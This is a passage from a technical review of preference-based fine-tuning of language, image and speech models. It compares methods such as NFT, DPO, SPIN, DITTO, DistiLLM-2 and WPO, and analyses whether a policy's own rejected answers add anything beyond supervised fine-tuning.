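The aim is to turn the policy into $\pi^{+}$, its own distribution restricted to right solutions. Because the mixture is known, any candidate for $\pi^{+}$ implies a matching $\pi^{-}$, so wrong solutions also carry information about $\pi^{+}$. If $\rho$ is a solution's current probability divided by its probability before the update, the loss is $-\log \rho$ for a right solution and

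$$-\log \frac{1 - c\rho}{1 - c}$$

for a wrong one. With unlimited data, minimizing the loss on wrong solutions alone would already produce $\pi^{+}$.

Unlike DPO's loss, NFT's gives little reward for pushing a wrong answer toward zero probability. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, the loss on a wrong solution can fall only from 0 to −0.29. The strength of the push is $c\rho/(1-c\rho)$, which drops from 0.33 to 0.03 once the solution is ten times less probable. In DPO at β = 0.1, the same drop in a rejected answer's probability leaves the pair with almost 90% of its initial weight, if the preferred answer's probability hasn't changed. In practice, NFT applies the formula to each token and sets a floor under the fraction inside the logarithm, which could otherwise become negative.

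NFT also weights problems by difficulty. On a problem the policy solves 90% of the time, each wrong solution counts nine times as much as each right one, so right and wrong solutions have equal total weight. With this weighting and one update per batch of samples, its gradient is identical to that of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for reasoning.

On Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT did significantly better than rejection fine-tuning and matched or beat GRPO and DAPO, another reinforcement learning method. Rejection fine-tuning learns from the policy's right solutions and discards the wrong ones, so most of NFT's advantage over it must come from learning from the wrong ones. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each policy generates its own training data and the two datasets diverge after the first update.

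NFT uses whole wrong solutions, which did not help when Setlur and colleagues paired them for DPO. One likely reason for the difference is that NFT's right and wrong solutions come from the same policy. Sound steps appear in both groups, so the upward and downward pushes on them partly cancel. Many of Setlur and colleagues' right solutions came from GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini, whose steps look different from the policy's, so the pushes would cancel less.

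### Distillation from text alone

Distillation trains a small model, the policy, to imitate a larger teacher. Papers on distillation call the policy the student. In *ORPO-Distill*, Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025) assumed that the developer sees only the teacher's text. They used the teacher's reasoning that led to the right answer as preferred examples and the policy's own reasoning that led to a wrong answer as rejected examples, with eight samples of each per question. They trained the policy with ORPO, which adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the SFT loss.

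The teacher was InternLM 2.5 7B-Chat. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks: GSM8K, medical exam questions, school science questions and two sets of general questions.

| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B | InternLM 2.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.36 | 39.10 |
| SFT, one teacher solution per question | 34.32 | 44.32 |
| SFT, several teacher solutions per question | 37.58 | 48.67 |
| ORPO, negatives from the initial policy | 41.36 | 53.93 |
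| ORPO, negatives from the latest policy | 38.97 | 50.46 |
| ORPO, half from each | 43.17 | 55.84 |

The best ORPO runs beat SFT trained on several teacher solutions by 5.6 and 7.2 points. The source of the negatives had about as large an effect. Resampling them from the latest policy after every epoch was worse than never refreshing them, and mixing the two was best. This order held for both models on all five benchmarks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the table gives only one score per setting.

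Singh and colleagues suggest that the latest policy's wrong answers are too similar to good reasoning and to each other. The result came from a loss without a reference model, so it may not carry over to SPIN, but mixing also helped Gemma-2B, which was trained with a SPIN-style loss.

A smaller experiment compared two authors for the rejected answers. The preferred answers were the teacher's right solutions in both runs, and the rejected ones were wrong solutions written either by the teacher or by the initial policy. For comparison, the first row adds the SFT result for InternLM 2.5 1.8B, whose scores in the main results match the last row:

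| Rejected answers | Medical questions | School science |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 40.56 | 42.15 |
| Teacher's wrong answers | 41.72 | 45.87 |
| Policy's wrong answers | 49.33 | 56.48 |

Rejected answers written by the policy helped far more than those written by the teacher, although all of them were wrong. A stylistic cue can't explain why the teacher's rejected answers did worse, because when the teacher writes both answers in a pair, its style can't reveal which one is preferred. A difference in style could still have made the policy's rejected answers more useful, because the policy may have gained from learning the teacher's way of reasoning as well as from unlearning its own errors.

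### Distillation with the teacher's probabilities

A developer who can run the teacher can use its token probabilities to grade each part of the policy's answer, rather than reject the whole answer. *DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a loss that has two parts. On the teacher's answers, the loss penalizes the policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. On the policy's answers, it penalizes the policy for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. For example, if the policy gives a word in its answer a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, training lowers the policy's probability for that word, but no correction is needed if both give it 0.5.

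Training used 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The table gives average win rates against answers from older OpenAI models on three sets of instructions, with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2-1.5B | Danube2-1.8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 30.33 | 27.02 | 28.62 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 41.83 | 40.11 | 50.27 |
| DistiLLM, the earlier version | 56.35 | 52.37 | 70.30 |
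| DistiLLM-2 | 58.69 | 56.45 | 74.83 |

DistiLLM-2 beat SFT on the teacher's answers by 16 to 25 points, but contrasting those answers with the policy's own explains only a small part of this gain. Most of it was already present with the earlier DistiLLM, which also trained on the policy's own answers with the teacher's probabilities but used the same loss for both kinds of answer. On one of the test sets, switching to separate losses added 0.8, 2.0 and 3.4 points for the three models.

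Ko and colleagues also tried to improve both the rejected and the chosen answers. For the rejected answers, they had the teacher accept or replace parts of the policy's draft, which gave text between the two models in quality. This made training less effective than using the policy's raw output. For the chosen answers, they replaced the Mistral-7B teacher's answers with those of stronger models such as Llama-3-8B, which also made the result worse. This second finding may not apply to DPO, because their loss gives extra weight to text to which the teacher assigns high probability and so suits the teacher's own answers.

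Using the teacher as DPO's reference model fails badly. The policy's own answers are probable under the policy and improbable under the teacher, so training starts with those pairs ranked badly wrong, and the loss keeps pushing the answers' probability down. In a test with GPT-2 that measured overlap with reference answers, this version scored 6.4, ordinary DPO 23.4 and DistiLLM-2 26.2. Refreshing the negatives every epoch made little difference in that test, since DPO still scored 22.8 and DistiLLM-2 26.1 with negatives from the initial policy only.

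### A handful of demonstrations

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write like one particular person after seeing fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, starts with a short SFT run on the examples. The policy then writes several texts for each prompt, and DPO trains it on three kinds of pairs:

- In 70% of the pairs, the person's text is preferred to the latest policy's.
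- In 20%, the person's text is preferred to an older policy's.
- In 10%, a newer policy's text is preferred to an older policy's.

The last kind assumes that the policy improves each time, which nothing guarantees. Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout.

The main test used seven texts from each of 20 authors, with a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct for each author. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

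| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.89 | 40.37 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.89 | 53.70 |
| SPIN | 51.56 | 62.13 |
| SFT | 56.78 | 73.89 |
| DITTO | 71.67 | 82.50 |

SPIN did worse than SFT on the same seven texts, by 5 points on one set and 12 on the other. DITTO beat SFT by 15 and 9 points. Changing one part of DITTO at a time on the emails and blog posts shows where SPIN probably went wrong:

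| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 70.1 |
| Without pairs of newer and older policies | 68.1 |
| Without older negatives | 63.6 |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3 |
| Reference model updated as in SPIN | 45.8 |

Updating the reference model did the most damage. Each update lets the policy move further toward the same seven texts, so it soon overfits. Yin and colleagues found the opposite with 7,600 dialogues. The two results are compatible if a fixed reference mainly protects against overfitting to very few targets.

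Fresh negatives mattered much more here than in *ORPO-Distill*, where refreshing all of them hurt performance. Mixing new and old negatives worked best in both.

GPT-4's judgments may be biased toward text that sounds like a language model, so Shaikh and colleagues also tested DITTO, but not SPIN, with 16 people. Each person supplied four emails, often by heavily editing a GPT-4 draft, and then compared new emails without knowing which method had written them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the person's emails in its prompt and 46.9% with a prompt the person wrote.

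Most of the benefit came from the first few examples. Going from one example to three raised the win rate by about 12% in relative terms, and going to seven brought the total gain to about 15%. Sampling ten negatives per example instead of two raised the win rate by 21%. Continuing beyond six rounds made the policy worse.

DITTO avoids the labeling problem that SPIN has with general instructions. When the aim is to sound like a certain author, that author's text is by definition better than the model's own response. The policy should learn the difference in style between the two, which is a misleading training signal in other settings.

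### Images

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) adapted SPIN to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The preferred images were the winners in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two generated images for the same prompt, and the policy generated the rejected images.

A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Countless sequences of steps can lead to the same image, so computing its total probability is impractical, and SPIN-Diffusion compares whole sequences instead. Each step follows a normal distribution, so the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a step depends on how closely each model predicts it. The loss decreases when the policy predicts the steps toward the preferred image better than the previous round's model did, and when it predicts the steps generated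 by that earlier model worse than that model did.

The method surpassed SFT after the first round. After the second, it surpassed a version of DPO for diffusion models on every metric, although DPO also used the losing images. After the third, its images scored higher than the original model's on PickScore in 79.8% of comparisons and on aesthetic score in 88.4%. Both scores are automatic, and PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices, so it favors the qualities that made the winning images win. Human ratings would be stronger evidence.

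### Speech

In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (October 2026), Vu, Zhao and Wang found that using human recordings as preferred examples often made the speech model being trained worse, while using speech from a stronger model usually helped.

They trained two speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, to prefer expert speech to their own. The expert speech came from either recordings in the LibriTTS collection or Qwen3-TTS, a larger speech model. They tested four losses. WPO is DPO with more weight on pairs that are probable under the policy. NCA, like APO-zero, scores the two answers separately. The table gives the word error rate on LibriTTS, the percentage of words a speech recognizer gets wrong, so lower is better.

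| Loss | CosyVoice, recordings | CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | GPT-SoVITS, recordings | GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 3.87 | 3.87 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DPO | 4.59 | 3.27 | 18.12 | 7.54 |
| WPO | 4.81 | 3.22 | 13.03 | 7.59 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 | 3.32 | 11.78 | 6.73 |
| NCA | 3.76 | 3.62 | 9.71 | 7.20 |

Synthetic speech was the better source in all eight comparisons. On a second test set, it was also better for CosyVoice, but for GPT-SoVITS the recordings did better with three of the four losses.

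One reason is that the recording passes through the policy's own audio code before the policy trains on it. This removed most of the recording's advantage in clarity over the policy's speech for CosyVoice, but very little of it for Qwen3-TTS.

The synthetic speech was also closer than the recordings to what the policies already produced. Before training, CosyVoice's average negative log-likelihood per token was 2.73 for the recordings, 2.51 for its own speech and 2.26 for the synthetic speech. The recordings were also the least probable of the three for GPT-SoVITS. Because the synthetic speech was both clearer and closer to the policies' own output, the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

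With recordings, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CosyVoice's error rate to 29.8% under DPO, but the rate stayed at 3.8% under APO-zero. APO-zero scores the answers separately, which evidently protects against a badly chosen β. A falling target probability wasn't always harmful, though. With Qwen3-TTS, DPO made the target speech less probable and still lowered the error rate from 3.87% to 3.27%.

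Vu and colleagues also tried a gentler first half of training for the second half to build on. In the first half, the preferred answer began with expert speech and ended with the policy's own continuation. In the second half, the preferred answer was entirely expert speech, and the partly trained policy generated new rejected answers. With recordings and DPO, this reduced CosyVoice's error rate from 4.59% to 4.26%, which was still worse than before training. With Qwen3-TTS, it raised the rate from 3.27% to 4.27%.

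The damage came in the second half, which added about one percentage point. By then the policy had improved, and training used its improved speech as the rejected examples. But the preferred answers and the optimizer's state changed at the same time, so the cause isn't certain.

The figures suggesting that the route protects GPT-SoVITS from the harm done by recordings look like a mistake. For three of the four losses, the published error rate, speaker similarity and quality score on LibriTTS are identical to the untrained model's in every digit.

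Without a run of SFT on the same expert speech, these comparisons can't show whether the rejected speech contributed anything.

### Which differences between tasks matter

Checking answers helps, but labeling them correctly isn't enough. Every rejected solution in Setlur and colleagues' whole-solution pairs was wrong, and DPO on those pairs still did not beat SFT. The successful methods also used the checker either to find the step that made a solution fail or to collect right and wrong solutions from the same policy.

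The evidence is mixed on whether preference pairs work better when the two answers are similar. The speech results and the success of the policy's own correct solutions in mathematics fit this idea. But in *ORPO-Distill*, the policy learned much less from pairs written entirely by the teacher than from pairs written by two models, even though the teacher's pairs were presumably closer in style. Similarity seems to help when it leaves the policy's own errors as the main difference between the answers, but the policy learns little from two similar answers that don't contain those errors.

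The number of targets matters more for which settings work than for whether the approach can work. With seven texts, DITTO needed a fixed reference model and old negatives, and SPIN's settings did worse than SFT. No experiment has varied the number of targets from a few to thousands on one task, so it is unknown when a developer should switch from one set of settings to the other.

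## Testing whether the model's own negatives cause the gain

When a policy improves after training on a teacher's answers paired with its own rejected answers, the rejected answers may have contributed little to the gain. The policy also trained on thousands of good answers, which in many studies a judge had picked from a pool. To test whether the rejected answers caused the gain, an experiment must remove or replace them and keep everything else the same.

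### The comparisons a fair test needs

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the pairs against SFT on the preferred answers | Prompts, preferred answers, number of steps | Whether the negatives add anything |
| The policy's own negatives against another model's | Preferred answers, quality and length of the negatives | Whether it matters that the policy wrote them |
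| Fresh negatives against stale ones | Everything except when the policy wrote them | Whether negatives have to keep up with the policy |
| Labels by source against labels by a judge | The answers themselves | Whether the judge deserves the credit |

Most published experiments lack at least one of these. Tsai and colleagues, for example, compared Direct Nash Optimization with SFT and found a gap of 11.6 points in length-controlled win rate. But their SFT run used top-rated answers from UltraFeedback, many of them by weak models from 2023, while the Direct Nash Optimization run also used new answers from GPT-4o. The gap therefore combines the effect of the pairs with that of a better teacher. They acknowledge that they didn't run SFT with a matched teacher. They also name a second missing control, a single DPO run on the first round's pairs with the same total number of updates, which would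 show whether sampling again in later rounds helps.

The choice of teacher can matter a lot. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Sharma and colleagues, who traced most of the improvement credited to AI feedback to the use of a weaker model for the SFT answers than for the feedback. SFT on GPT-4's answers alone beat the feedback pipelines in that study.

Each run also needs its own learning-rate search. When Tsai and colleagues tried two rates a factor of ten apart, win rates against an older GPT-4 differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, which is more than most of the effects in dispute here.

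DPO also takes more compute than SFT for the same number of steps. Each DPO step processes two answers instead of one and needs their probabilities under the reference model, and the negatives have to be sampled first. SFT could take many more steps in the same time, so a developer choosing between the two would want to compare them at equal time as well as at equal steps.

### Why fresh negatives should cancel out

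Theorem 4.5 of Pan and colleagues predicts the result of the first comparison when the negatives are always fresh. It assumes that the preferred answers come from a fixed distribution, and that at every step the current policy writes new negatives, independently of the preferred answers. Write $z$ for the implicit reward of the rejected answer minus that of the preferred one. The DPO gradient is then the average of

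$$-\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big], \quad z = \hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)$$

The argument has four steps:

1. When β is small, both implicit rewards stay near zero, so $z$ does too. Near zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. Every pair therefore has a weight of about one half.
2. The average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers is exactly zero. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, this average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always one.
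3. With a constant weight of one half, the rejected answers therefore contribute nothing on average. What remains is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$.
4. The smaller part of the weight, $z/4$, leaves two corrections. The rejected answer's reward multiplied by its own gradient averages to $\beta\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, a pull toward the reference model. The other correction slightly changes the weights of the preferred answers.

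Put together, the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{SFT loss}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

At β = 0.1, the KL term has a coefficient of only 0.05, so DPO with fresh negatives is nearly the same as SFT with a weak KL penalty.

Step 2 doesn't depend on how good the negatives are. Even if half of the policy's answers are nonsense, pushing down a random sample of them has no average effect, because pushing down one answer raises the probability of the others, and these changes cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly within a batch, which contains only a few sampled negatives, so the negatives add noise to the gradient. Once the policy matches the preferred answers, the preferred and rejected answers contribute equal noise, so the negatives double the gradient's variance.

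The last correction in step 4 weights each preferred answer differently, with more weight on those that have gained the least probability, though Pan and colleagues write it as a small number added to the half. The correction still involves only the preferred answers' gradients, so the comparison with SFT holds.

The approximation in step 1 is more fragile. In the earlier worked pair, the margin was 0.7 and the true weight was 0.33, close to the 0.325 given by the straight-line approximation. At a margin of 3, the true weight is 0.05, but the approximation gives −0.25, and a weight can't be negative. The theorem therefore describes the early part of training, or pairs that the policy finds hard to separate. When a stylistic cue reveals the source of a response, the margin can pass 3 quickly.

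### Online DPO against continued SFT

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction with Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They took the best available answer to each prompt and trained the model either with SFT on those answers alone or with "online DPO", which paired them with the policy's own answers as negatives. Their earlier runs used the same best answers with other models' negatives, so the table also shows the range of those results across the four quality tiers.

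| Dataset and training | Length-controlled win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, own negatives | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| Open Assistant 2, others' negatives | 19.2–20.9 | 62.6–62.8 | 71.4–72.7 | 47.4–49.1 | 78.4–79.3 |
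| UltraFeedback, continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, own negatives | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback, others' negatives | 33.6–36.5 | 62.5–64.8 | 76.0–77.4 | 58.6–62.2 | 79.0–80.8 |

SFT alone produced over 90% of online DPO's gain in win rate on both datasets. Online DPO was slightly ahead on nine of the ten scores, so the negatives may help a little. The largest lead, 1.8 points of win rate on UltraFeedback, is an average over three runs and could be partly noise.

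The rows with other models' negatives support the theorem, though the paper doesn't discuss this. On MMLU, the runs with the policy's own negatives scored within half a point of SFT, and every run with other models' negatives scored higher than both. The IFEval results on UltraFeedback show the same pattern. We would expect this if the policy's own negatives cancel and other models' negatives don't. Comparing the two sets of runs is also a rough version of the second comparison in the list of controls, and the policy's own negatives did better only on the UltraFeedback win rate. However, the paper doesn't report how good the policy's own answers were, so the negatives may have differed in quality.

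The SFT and DPO runs differed in two optimizer settings, one of which was the peak learning rate ($10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO). The factor of $\beta/2$ in the theorem also makes DPO's gradient 20 times smaller than SFT's at $\beta = 0.1$, but this matters little because both runs used AdamW, which rescales gradients by their recent size.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the current policy kept generating new negatives during training. Pan and colleagues define the online setting that way, but the only sampling procedure they specify, for a different experiment, draws all the answers from the SFT checkpoint before training starts. If the online run did the same, its negatives came from an outdated policy and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

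### What staleness changes

In the original SPIN experiment, the first round made about 1,560 updates on the same 50,000 negatives, and only the first update used negatives from the current policy. This can break the link with SFT, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the model has one free logit (the score that it turns into a probability) for each possible answer. Raising the log-probability of answers drawn from the dataset pushes the logit of answer $k$ by $p_k - \pi_k$ on average, where $p_k$ is the answer's share of the dataset and $\pi_k$ its current probability. Lowering the log-probability of negatives drawn from a distribution $q$ pushes the same logit by $-(q_k - \pi_k)$. If every pair has the same weight, the total is

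$$(p_k - \pi_k) - (q_k - \pi_k) = p_k - q_k$$

With fresh negatives, $q$ is the current policy, so the push is $p_k - \pi_k$, the same as in SFT, and it shrinks to zero as the policy reaches the dataset's distribution. With stale negatives, $q$ is the policy from the start of the round, so the push stays the same at every step, even after the policy has passed the target.

The table shows this calculation, not measured results, for the earlier example, in which the dataset gives one of two answers 70% of the time and the policy initially gives that answer 60% of the time. Each step adds the push to the logits.

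| Negatives | Start | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh at every step | 60.0% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Half fresh, half from the start | 60.0% | 68.1% | 74.0% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| All from the start | 60.0% | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The three runs look alike at first. The fresh run then settles at the target, while the stale run heads toward 100%. The mixed run settles at 80%, which exaggerates the difference between the dataset and the starting policy.

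In the full loss, the weights of well-separated pairs shrink, so the run with stale negatives eventually stops. By Theorem 5.4, it stops at exactly 70% if β is 1, but at 99.2% if β is 0.1. A small β therefore makes training with fresh negatives behave like SFT and lets training with stale negatives overshoot badly.

Overshooting can briefly make the policy better than its target responses if those responses differ from the policy's own mainly in quality. SFT can't do this because its updates shrink to zero as the policy approaches the targets. If the theory is roughly right, any advantage SPIN has over well-tuned SFT comes from its negatives going stale within each round, the KL term, or a lucky choice of hyperparameters.

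Some of the earlier experiments fit this account. In both *ORPO-Distill* and DITTO, a mixture of old and new negatives worked best, although neither used SPIN's loss and settings.

It is also unclear how often a developer has to refresh the samples for them to count as fresh. Tsai and colleagues cite Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who found that updating the sampling model only every few steps worked as well as updating it every step, and much better than training on fixed data. But they compared whole training procedures, so their comparison doesn't show what the negatives contributed.

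### Weighting pairs by how on-policy they are

The best-known evidence for on-policy negatives came out more than a year before the theorem. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, kept a fixed dataset of other models' answers and gave more weight to pairs that the policy might have written itself. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$, where

$$w(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

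Here $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. An answer the policy could easily have sampled gets a weight near 1, and one whose tokens are typically half as probable gets about 0.5. Without the denominator, the policy's own answers to difficult prompts would get low weights just because the policy is less certain there.

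Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs from other models, and on a "hybrid" set in which GPT-4 Turbo rated five answers sampled from the policy and one that it wrote itself. The table gives length-controlled win rates averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Mistral-7B after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 9.5 | 26.0 |
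| DPO, other models' pairs | 20.6 (0.7) | 28.2 (0.5) |
| WPO, other models' pairs | 24.4 (1.4) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| DPO, hybrid pairs | 37.9 (1.2) | 44.2 (1.2) |
| WPO, hybrid pairs | 42.0 (1.7) | 45.8 (1.3) |

On the other models' pairs, weighting added 3.8 and 5.6 points, well outside the variation between runs. They then tested each answer's weight alone. Using only the rejected answer's weight worked about as well as using both. Using only the preferred answer's weight was always worse than using both, and in most settings it was worse than plain DPO. They conclude that the rejected answers should be on-policy, and that being on-policy matters much less for the preferred ones.

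This result can be consistent with Pan and colleagues' theorem because the two studies compare different things. The theorem compares on-policy negatives with no negatives. WPO compares more plausible negatives with less plausible ones, but doesn't compare either with SFT on the preferred answers. The two results would both hold if on-policy negatives had no effect and implausible negatives did harm. The squeezing effect is a reason to expect such harm, since lowering the probability of an already improbable answer mostly raises the probability of whatever the policy already prefers.

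WPO also changes more than the mix of pairs, because its weight uses the current policy's probabilities and so falls as training makes a negative less likely. At β = 0.01, which Zhou and colleagues used, DPO can lower a negative's probability a long way before its own weight shrinks. If the log-probability of a 200-token negative drops by 100, WPO cuts the pair's weight by roughly another 40%, ignoring changes in the denominator. Part of the benefit may come from this falling weight, which would help even if all the negatives had started out equally plausible.

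Finally, no answer in the first dataset came from the policy. An answer that resembles the policy's may lack the policy's mistakes, so WPO can't show the effect of using the policy's own answers as rejected examples. The hybrid pairs contain the policy's answers, but a judge decided which ones to reject.

### A little on-policy data

Pan and colleagues also replaced some of their UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included the policy's own answers. They did this once with very good preferred answers and once with mediocre ones.

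| Preferred answers | On-policy share | Length-controlled win rate | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Mediocre | 0% | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Mediocre | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

When the preferred answers were good, changing about 4,200 of the 41,600 pairs raised the win rate by 4.9 points and the GSM8K score by 1.4, although the TruthfulQA score fell by 1.9. With mediocre preferred answers, the win rate rose by 1.9 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good preferred answers but can't make up for poor ones.

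The second gain is probably even smaller. The paper reports an average reward score of −4.18 for the mediocre preferred answers, which would put them in its "medium" tier. But every score in the 0% row matches the run that preferred the "low" tier, whose preferred answers average −4.90. Measured against the run that preferred the medium tier, which scored 26.7, the gains would be 1.0 and 0.7.

The sampling procedure makes it hard to tell whether the negatives caused the gain. For each chosen prompt, the SFT checkpoint generated eight answers and a reward model picked the best one. If this answer scored above the existing preferred answer, it became the new preferred answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected answer. Some of the new pairs may therefore have had better preferred answers, and the reward model labeled all of them. The paper states that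 the preferred answers stayed the same, which can be true only if the checkpoint's best answer never scored above the existing preferred answer.

Each rejected policy answer was the best of eight samples, so these negatives were much stronger than SPIN's random samples. They came from the SFT checkpoint and were not regenerated during training. Doubling their share brought no further gain, and the online run, whose negatives all came from the policy, scored 37.6, below both mixtures. The benefit seems to come from including a modest number of difficult, judged comparisons among many ordinary ones, rather than from rejecting the policy's answers by default.

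### Negatives that clearly help

In several studies, negatives that the policy hadn't written produced a gain that SFT on the same preferred answers did not. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. *Olmo 3* reports the same comparison for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with Qwen3-32B's answers preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. The scores are averages over each study's benchmarks.

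| Policy | Start | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

DPO improved all three models, whereas SFT on the same preferred answers made them worse. For the Olmo model, SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 58.8 to 66.3 and on a set of programming problems from 67.0 to 72.6. The model trained with DPO was still ahead after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging 74.1 compared with 71.9 for the one that skipped DPO, although these were single runs.

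The formula $p - q$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy answers correctly 60% of the time, while the preferred answers are correct 50% of the time and the rejected ones 30%. SFT pushes the policy toward the preferred answers, so correct answers become less likely (50 − 60 = −10). Training on the pairs pushes it in the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so correct answers become more likely (50 − 30 = +20). If the negatives were the policy's own fresh answers, the push would be −10, the same as in SFT. Negatives from a much weaker model can therefore improve the policy's accuracy in a case where its own answers would reduce it.

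This explanation fits the Llama results better than the Olmo result. *Olmo 3* suggests that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the data the Olmo model had already trained on. But Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the policy, so something other than the rate of correct answers must have made SFT harmful there.

Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's, which raised its average score by 0.4 points. SFT on its own answers alone lowered the average by 1.2 points, so the gain has to come from the smaller model's answers used as negatives.

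*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the pattern to long chains of reasoning. SFT on answers from a weak 7-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, but DPO with those answers as preferred and a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as rejected made it better. SFT also helped when the answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. DPO gave similar results with the weak and the strong data, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers seems to matter most when the preferred answers are too poor to imitate.

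SFT can still outperform DPO when the preferred answers are good. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) studied models that fill a gap in code, using incorrect completions from frontier models as negatives. SFT on the correct completions alone scored within about one point of ORPO on exact match, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The task requires the model to stop exactly where the gap ends, but the paper suggests that DPO can reward any text that differs from the rejected completion, including text that runs on too long.

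*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of preferred answers and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, then measures how much each part moves the model during training toward the answers it gives at the end. For Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback, most of this movement came from the first part, and the second had no clear effect in that direction. The negatives could still be useful, because the method doesn't measure whether the model's answers improve.

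### When on-policy pairs did not help

The two studies that directly compared on-policy with off-policy pairs found that the better choice depended on the model. Zhou and colleagues got slightly better results with other models' pairs when training Mistral-7B, and with the policy's own pairs when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attribute the Mistral result to the poor quality of that model's samples, since a policy that trains on its own best answers can only imitate what it already writes.

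Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, found much larger differences. They used one judge, a small ranking model, to label both kinds of pairs, and trained for two rounds. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
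| One round, off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, on-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

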